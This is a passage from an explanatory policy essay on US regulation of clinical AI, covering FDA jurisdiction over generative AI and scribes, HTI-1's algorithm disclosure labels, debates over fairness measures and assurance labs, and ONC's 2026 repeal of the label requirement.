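Digital scribes are further from the FDA's reach. Six weeks after the Penn conference, the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) gave clinical documentation as an example of an administrative function and noted that some uses of generative AI fall outside the agency's jurisdiction. The position changes when software adds its own medical conclusions. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not enforce device rules on software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis, as long as a professional reviews the result. Software that analyses the scan itself remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) calls this allowance for summaries a "new nod" to documentation tools and says many in the industry had been waiting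 for it.

HTI-1 is a poor fit for an AI scribe that only writes down what was said, because such a tool does little to support decisions. The rule fits better if the scribe also suggests a diagnosis, but it doesn't cover a separate company's scribe unless a certified developer offers it. Section 1557 could matter if a scribe made more mistakes with patients who speak accented English and their care suffered as a result.

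### The gaps he saw

Tripathi was cautious about new law in his House testimony of December 2023, writing that HHS was reviewing how AI fitted into existing rules and "exploring areas where additional statutory authority may be necessary". As an example of how far existing powers could stretch, he cited a requirement for private insurers in Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. From January 2024, they had to judge whether treatment was necessary from the individual patient's circumstances, and could not rely on an algorithm that ignored them. HTI-1 does not apply to insurers' AI, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services could act because it pays those insurers.

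By March 2024 he was more definite. In *A conversation about the HHS plan on AI in health care*, an interview in The Washington Post's newsletter The Health 202, he said the tasks in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 were "all things that we believe we can accomplish today" and that the HHS task force would identify gaps and ways to fill them. HMP Global Learning Network's *Interim Plan on Responsible Use of AI in Health Care* (2024) reports him as saying that new authority and resources seemed unavoidable in the long run, but this is a paraphrase and may be stronger than what he said.

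The two statements are compatible, because the order mostly asked HHS for plans and strategies, which need no new powers. It required a strategic plan, a way to assess the quality of AI products, help for providers in complying with discrimination law, a strategy for AI in drug development, and a safety programme. The safety programme was to work with patient safety organisations, which collect confidential reports of medical errors, on a common way to identify errors caused by AI. It would have applied to Epic's feature whether or not the feature was a device, but it would have found harmful drafts only after doctors had sent them.

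The other possibility was testing before release. In his testimony, Tripathi said HHS would "evaluate the need for" an assurance lab, which would test algorithms and check their performance. Later that month he went further in his own name, co-writing an article in the medical journal JAMA with John Halamka of Mayo Clinic Platform, among others, that proposed a nationwide network of such labs. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of technology companies and large medical centres, took up the idea.

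The main argument for labs is that some hospitals cannot test products themselves. At Penn, the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen said he worried about whether review could keep up with the spread of LLMs, particularly at safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients. He also wondered how hospitals could warn one another about a bad model without being sued for defamation. A shared lab could help with both problems.

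Critics, including Republican members of Congress, objected that established companies and elite hospitals would run the labs and end up judging their competitors' products. That objection is serious, though independent ownership could answer it. The technical problem is harder to solve because a model can perform differently from one hospital to the next, as Tripathi himself had told Congress. Even if a model passed at a central lab, each hospital would still have some testing to do. HHS had not set up a network of these labs by the time he left.

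### What survived the change of administration

HHS published its strategic plan on 10 January 2025, about three months later than Tripathi had told The Washington Post to expect it. The plan's four goals were to encourage innovation and adoption, promote trustworthy use, widen access to the technology, and train the workforce. It created no new legal duties. Ten days later President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required both the plan and the safety programme.

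The law Tripathi described at Penn did not depend on that order. The Cures Act sets the limits on the FDA, Section 1557 is a statute, and HTI-1 is a regulation that HHS can amend only through a formal process. ONC began that process in December 2025 with HTI-5, which proposes to remove the model card requirement.

HHS has shifted its emphasis towards adoption. It issued a new AI strategy on 4 December 2025 and later that month asked the public how regulation, payment and research could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. *The June 25 HHS Update on AI in Clinical Care* (2026), a post on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, reports that HHS's deputy chief AI officer, Arman Sharma, told a webinar in June 2026 that the responses showed a need for coordination, help with adoption and better evaluation. An AI model wrote the post from an automatic transcript, so the details may be unreliable.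 If the post is right, officials under both administrations have wanted better ways to measure how well clinical tools work.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, up from the roughly 690 that Tripathi reported to Congress. None of them uses generative AI, an HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told the same outlet that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said companies prefer products such as administrative tools until the agency makes clear what it will require. By her account, the boundary Tripathi pointed to at Penn now influences which products companies build.

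On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and invited comments until 19 October. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency is considering two measures of risk: how much the software does on its own, and how bad the consequences of an error would be. Drafted replies would probably score low on the first measure because a doctor sends them, but the consequences of an error could be as bad as severe. According to the FDA's announcement, a device would have to show competence before release in tests loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. This approach would apply only to products that already count as devices, so it would not by itself cover Epic's feature.

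The agency also left open the question Tripathi had raised in 2023. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not address whether its ideas would need new legal authority. Lenz thinks the proposed checks before release fit within existing powers, but that monitoring products after release may require new ones.

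## Why did he choose disclosure over approval, and has it worked?

Where the law required no approval, Tripathi wanted developers to tell hospitals more about their tools and hospitals to decide for themselves. So far nobody has shown that this improved the tools hospitals use. ONC has repealed the disclosure requirement, effective 28 December 2026.

"We're not approving these in the way that FDA approves medical devices," Tripathi told Tradeoffs two days after HTI-1 became final. He thought the industry was still far from agreeing on how to judge algorithms and described disclosure as a first step towards agreement.

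### What the label contains

Tripathi compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. Certified developers had to provide 31 items of information, in nine categories, for each predictive tool they supplied. Becker's Hospital Review reported when HTI-1 took effect in February 2024 that the aim was to inform users about an algorithm's "fairness, appropriateness, validity, effectiveness, and safety" (FAVES). Developers had until 1 January 2025 to supply the labels.

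The table shows what the nine categories might contain for two invented products, a score that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days and an LLM that drafts replies to patients' messages.

| Category | Readmission score | LLM that drafts replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, funding and output | A percentage | Free text |
| Purpose | Adults going home from hospital | Almost any question a patient sends |
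| Uses to avoid | Children, hospice patients | Hard to list in full |
| Training data and inputs | Past admissions at named hospitals | Mostly known only to the company that built the model |
| Steps taken to make it fair | Comparison of errors by race, sex and age | The same, but for every kind of question |
| Outside validation | A test at a hospital that supplied no training data | Clinicians' ratings of sample drafts |
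| Measured performance | Share of readmissions caught, share of false warnings | No single right answer to score against |
| Monitoring | Monthly comparison of forecasts with readmissions | Somebody has to reread the drafts |
| Updates | Retraining once a year | The supplier may swap the underlying model |

A label could have helped with one well-known failure. A 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, described in a letter to HHS (California Department of Justice, 2026), examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for intensive support. The algorithm treated high health costs as a sign of high need. Black patients tend to have less access to care and therefore cost less, so it underestimated how ill they were. Tripathi credited the team's research with helping to alert ONC to the problem. If a hospital committee had read on a label that the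 algorithm predicted costs, the committee might have asked why it didn't predict illness.

The no-show algorithm that Tripathi liked to describe is a harder case for disclosure. The California letter mentions one at the University of California San Francisco that led to more double-booking of poor and marginalised patients, which may well be the one he meant. A complete label could still have made the algorithm look good, because the harm came from the double-booking. The developer would have had to foresee the double-booking to warn against it.

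LLMs make this problem worse because they have so many uses. The same letter cites a study led by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, that tested LLMs on psychiatric cases. Two models left out medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case stated the patient's race, but suggested it when the case did not. An overall accuracy score would not show this difference. A developer can narrow the task by labelling one feature, such as drafted replies, instead of the whole model, but may still know little about how another company trained the underlying model.

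### How disclosure was supposed to raise quality

Tripathi expected buyers to put pressure on developers. A hospital comparing two algorithms would see that one developer had filled in every field, while the other had given poor information or "left the fields blank". Developers would then have a reason to test their products properly, so that they had something to report.

He also thought disclosure would make people more willing to use AI. At the House hearing in December 2023, he said that worry about a "black box" was holding back adoption, according to Medical Economics. In May 2024, he told MedCity News at the Reuters Digital Health conference that the rule would "spur more adoption" and, he hoped, raise quality (*ONC Chief*, 2024). He added that some hospitals had begun to demand the same disclosures from companies outside the certification programme. If that became common, the rule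 would have affected many developers it did not bind.

One weakness of this mechanism is that comparing labels is most useful to buyers who have a choice, and a 2022 study found that Epic and Oracle Health together had more than 70% of the hospital EHR market. A hospital won't replace its whole record system over one tool's poor label, though it can leave the tool switched off or look for another company's version.

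Blank fields may also have been less visible than Tripathi suggested. According to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*, ONC proposed requiring certified software to clearly indicate when information about another company's tool was unavailable, but dropped the requirement from the final rule.

A study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota found that hospitals do not always test AI for accuracy and bias. Nong worried that rich hospitals would protect their patients while others struggled to, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. A label costs a small hospital less than running its own test, so it could narrow that gap, but only if someone there can read it critically.

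### Why he would not define fairness

HTI-1 required developers to describe how they had tried to make a tool fair, but did not specify a measure of fairness. If ONC had tried to be that prescriptive, Tripathi told the Tradeoffs audience, "I can guarantee that we would be precisely wrong."

Suppose that 40 of 100 patients in one group return to hospital, and 20 of 100 in another. A model identifies three-quarters of the returning patients in each group, and three-quarters of its warnings in each group are correct. It performs equally well for both groups by these two measures, but patients who stay well get false warnings more often in the first group (10 of 60, or 17%) than in the second (5 of 80, or 6%).

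So one developer could report the first two measures and call the model fair, while a critic could cite the third and call it unfair. Better engineering would not fully settle the argument, because as long as the groups return to hospital at different rates, a model that correctly flags anyone cannot be equal on all three measures unless it gives no false warnings. Which measure matters most depends on what a warning leads to. A false warning does little harm if the patient gets an extra phone call, but serious harm if the patient loses a place in a rehabilitation unit.

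Tripathi's alternative was to let companies try different methods and standardise later. He said most standards imposed from the top down are terrible, and the best ones start with people who have a problem to solve. Once they have narrowed the options to about four variants, the government can get everyone to agree on one.

Dan Gorenstein, the moderator, pointed out a drawback of waiting. He asked what a buyer is supposed to do with two labels if one reports "x, y, z" and the other "one, two, three". This is a problem for Tripathi's argument, because he was relying on buyers to compare labels. The rule fixed the headings, so buyers could see from the start which labels were missing an answer, but they could not compare two different kinds of fairness score.

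Some agreement on format did emerge. Researchers at Duke published a label for a sepsis model in March 2020, years before HTI-1, and later revised it to fit the rule, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) made its own template, and CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) reports that 36 "health systems and AI solution partners" were moving forward with it by March 2025. This is roughly the bottom-up process Tripathi wanted, though agreeing on a measure of fairness is much harder than sharing a template.

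### Who was supposed to read it

James Ellzy, a physician and the chief health officer of Oracle Health Government Services, was on stage with Tripathi. His company would have to produce the labels, and he said it was struggling with how to display them. A letter grade or a number would be quick to read, but the reasons for not using an algorithm can take a long time to explain.

Ellzy said that as a doctor he would want "something I can digest in seconds." In a 20-minute appointment he has to win the patient's trust, take a history and do an examination, which leaves perhaps five minutes to decide what to do. He wanted the software to show him, for example, a 97% chance that its advice applied to the patient in front of him, rather than a description of the population behind the model.

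That would be useful, but it is much harder to produce than a label. A developer can test a model and find that it was right for 97% of patients. But the figure for one patient could be much lower, especially if the test included few similar patients.

Tripathi agreed with Ellzy about the time pressure. He said ONC had first proposed letting doctors click through to the information, but commenters warned that this would clutter the screen and confuse people. In the final version, the customer chooses a limited set of users who can see the information. He gave the example of Mayo Clinic, where he did not yet work. Its governance committee could read the labels, decide which tools to switch on, and then decide whether doctors should see the labels too.

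Tripathi's version is right, and the MedCity article's is too broad in saying that the EHR displays the information to any clinician who wants it. HTI-1 required developers to give access to "a limited set of identified users", as Healthcare Dive reported when ONC finalised the rule. A hospital could choose to open the labels to every doctor.

Ellzy told the audience that he had arrived wanting more standards up front but that Tripathi had persuaded him otherwise. Ellzy still expected ONC to become more prescriptive later, once companies had learned what worked.

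### Objections to the rule

Epic, Amazon and Google all opposed the draft of HTI-1, according to Becker's, though Tripathi called the public feedback "tremendous". Many commenters feared having to expose trade secrets. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*, ONC replied that it saw no new risks to proprietary information. That seems mostly right for the label, since developers can describe a training set without handing it over. Developers also had to post a public summary of how they managed risks such as bias and inaccuracy.

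The developers' complaint about uneven treatment was stronger, since competitors outside the certification programme did not have to write labels. An audience member at the Tradeoffs event raised a related worry, that big companies can afford to take part in rule-making and will recommend what suits them. Tripathi pointed to ONC's advisory committee and said he was open to hearing from anyone, but admitted that small companies often lack the time and resources.

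People concerned with patient safety have the opposite objection, that disclosure does not keep a bad tool away from patients. KFF Health News' *Trump and Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards for AI Healthcare Tools* (May 2026) quotes Raj Ratwani, a researcher at the hospital system MedStar Health who studies how people use technology, as saying that there is "currently no safeguard in place" at the federal level to vet AI scribes. The article also describes a comparison of 11 scribes for the Veterans Health Administration, in which the software wrote worse notes than humans did in five simulated scenarios. The researchers did not name the vendors, for "contractual reasons", so hospitals cannot find out which scribe performed worst.

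Approval before release would answer Ratwani's objection more directly than a label would. It would also be slow, and it could not guarantee that a tool would work equally well at every hospital. But Tripathi's reasons for not prescribing a measure of fairness are weaker as arguments against having any minimum standard at all. A regulator can require a developer to test a tool on patients before selling it without deciding which of three fairness measures is best.

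### Did hospitals use the labels?

There is very little evidence on whether disclosure has worked. In December 2025 ONC, by then under the Trump administration, proposed dropping the requirement. It wrote that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one of the items. It also said it had no public evidence of benefits to patient care, "such as removing deficient or untested algorithms", according to Healthcare Dive.

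The labels had then been mandatory for less than a year, and a hospital that rejected a tool after reading its label would have had little reason to say so publicly. ONC's statement is therefore weak evidence that nobody used the labels, though it shows that the benefits Tripathi predicted had not become visible.

ONC later said that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule. Ellzy could have predicted that in 2023, and Tripathi had designed the final version around it. Whether governance and purchasing committees read the labels is more relevant, and counting doctors' clicks does not show that.

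The evidence in favor of disclosure is mostly about hospitals' need for information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an inquiry into hospital algorithms in August 2022. Many hospitals told his office that they could not see how a tool worked and relied on the vendor's assurance that it was unbiased. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether that reduced bias. This is good evidence that hospitals needed more information, but the inquiry began well before the labels existed, so it can't show that the labels helped.

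Bonta also cited a survey in which about 90% of more than 150 CHAI members rated transparency as important. But they belonged to a group that promotes AI labels, and it is easy to call transparency important in a survey. He wrote in his letter that 36 health systems had adopted CHAI's template, but CHAI's own figure includes technology companies.

A proper test would compare hospitals' purchasing decisions before and after January 2025 and check whether tools with fuller labels performed better on local patients. Without a test like this, Tripathi's claim that labels would raise quality remains a reasonable guess.

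### The repeal

ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office. The label requirement is therefore still in force in early December, with about three weeks left.

ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but it removed only 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It still went ahead with its AI proposals, removing the whole label requirement and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, which included watching for a decline in performance after release.

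Thomas Keane, who now holds Tripathi's old post, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". ONC cited the lack of use and argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. HHS expects the whole rule, not only the end of the labels, to save $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule*).

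The argument about the FDA is the weakest, because many of the tools are not medical devices and the agency never reviews them. The discrimination rule does apply, but to hospitals, and Bonta argued in his letter of 27 February 2026 that they need the labels to comply with it. He also answered the complaint about uneven treatment, saying that ONC should not lower its standards to a "lowest common denominator". That is a fair answer, but it still leaves certified companies with a cost that some of their competitors do not have.

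A large majority of commenters on the label opposed removing it, according to Nonalgorithmic. The American Hospital Association told ONC that the information was "critical to foster trust in AI tools", and the American College of Physicians gave a similar warning. Tripathi had likewise argued in 2023 that doctors would adopt AI more readily if they knew more about it.

Industry views on the proposals varied. Abridge, which makes AI scribes, told KFF Health News that it broadly supported them. Leigh Burchell of the developer Altera Digital Health said that members of the EHR developers' trade group had "a lot of different perspectives" on the labels, though the group thought companies should be open about the data behind their tools. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of the changes in a statement that did not mention the labels.

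In the KFF article, the phrase "not super useful" describes Abridge's note-taking software, not the labels, though it could easily be misread. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland who uses the software, said that he and his colleagues end up correcting its notes, and that it misses emotional tone, which matters a great deal with manic patients.

Hospitals can still ask for the 31 items in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. They can also record how often staff overrule a tool. The essay's example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Some of those may have been doubtful cases that the system was right to refer to a person. A label written before the pilot could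 not have included these figures, and they are public only because Medicare kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them.

A large hospital system can probably get the same information from a vendor by contract. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to draft the contract terms, so it stands to lose the most when the federal requirement ends.
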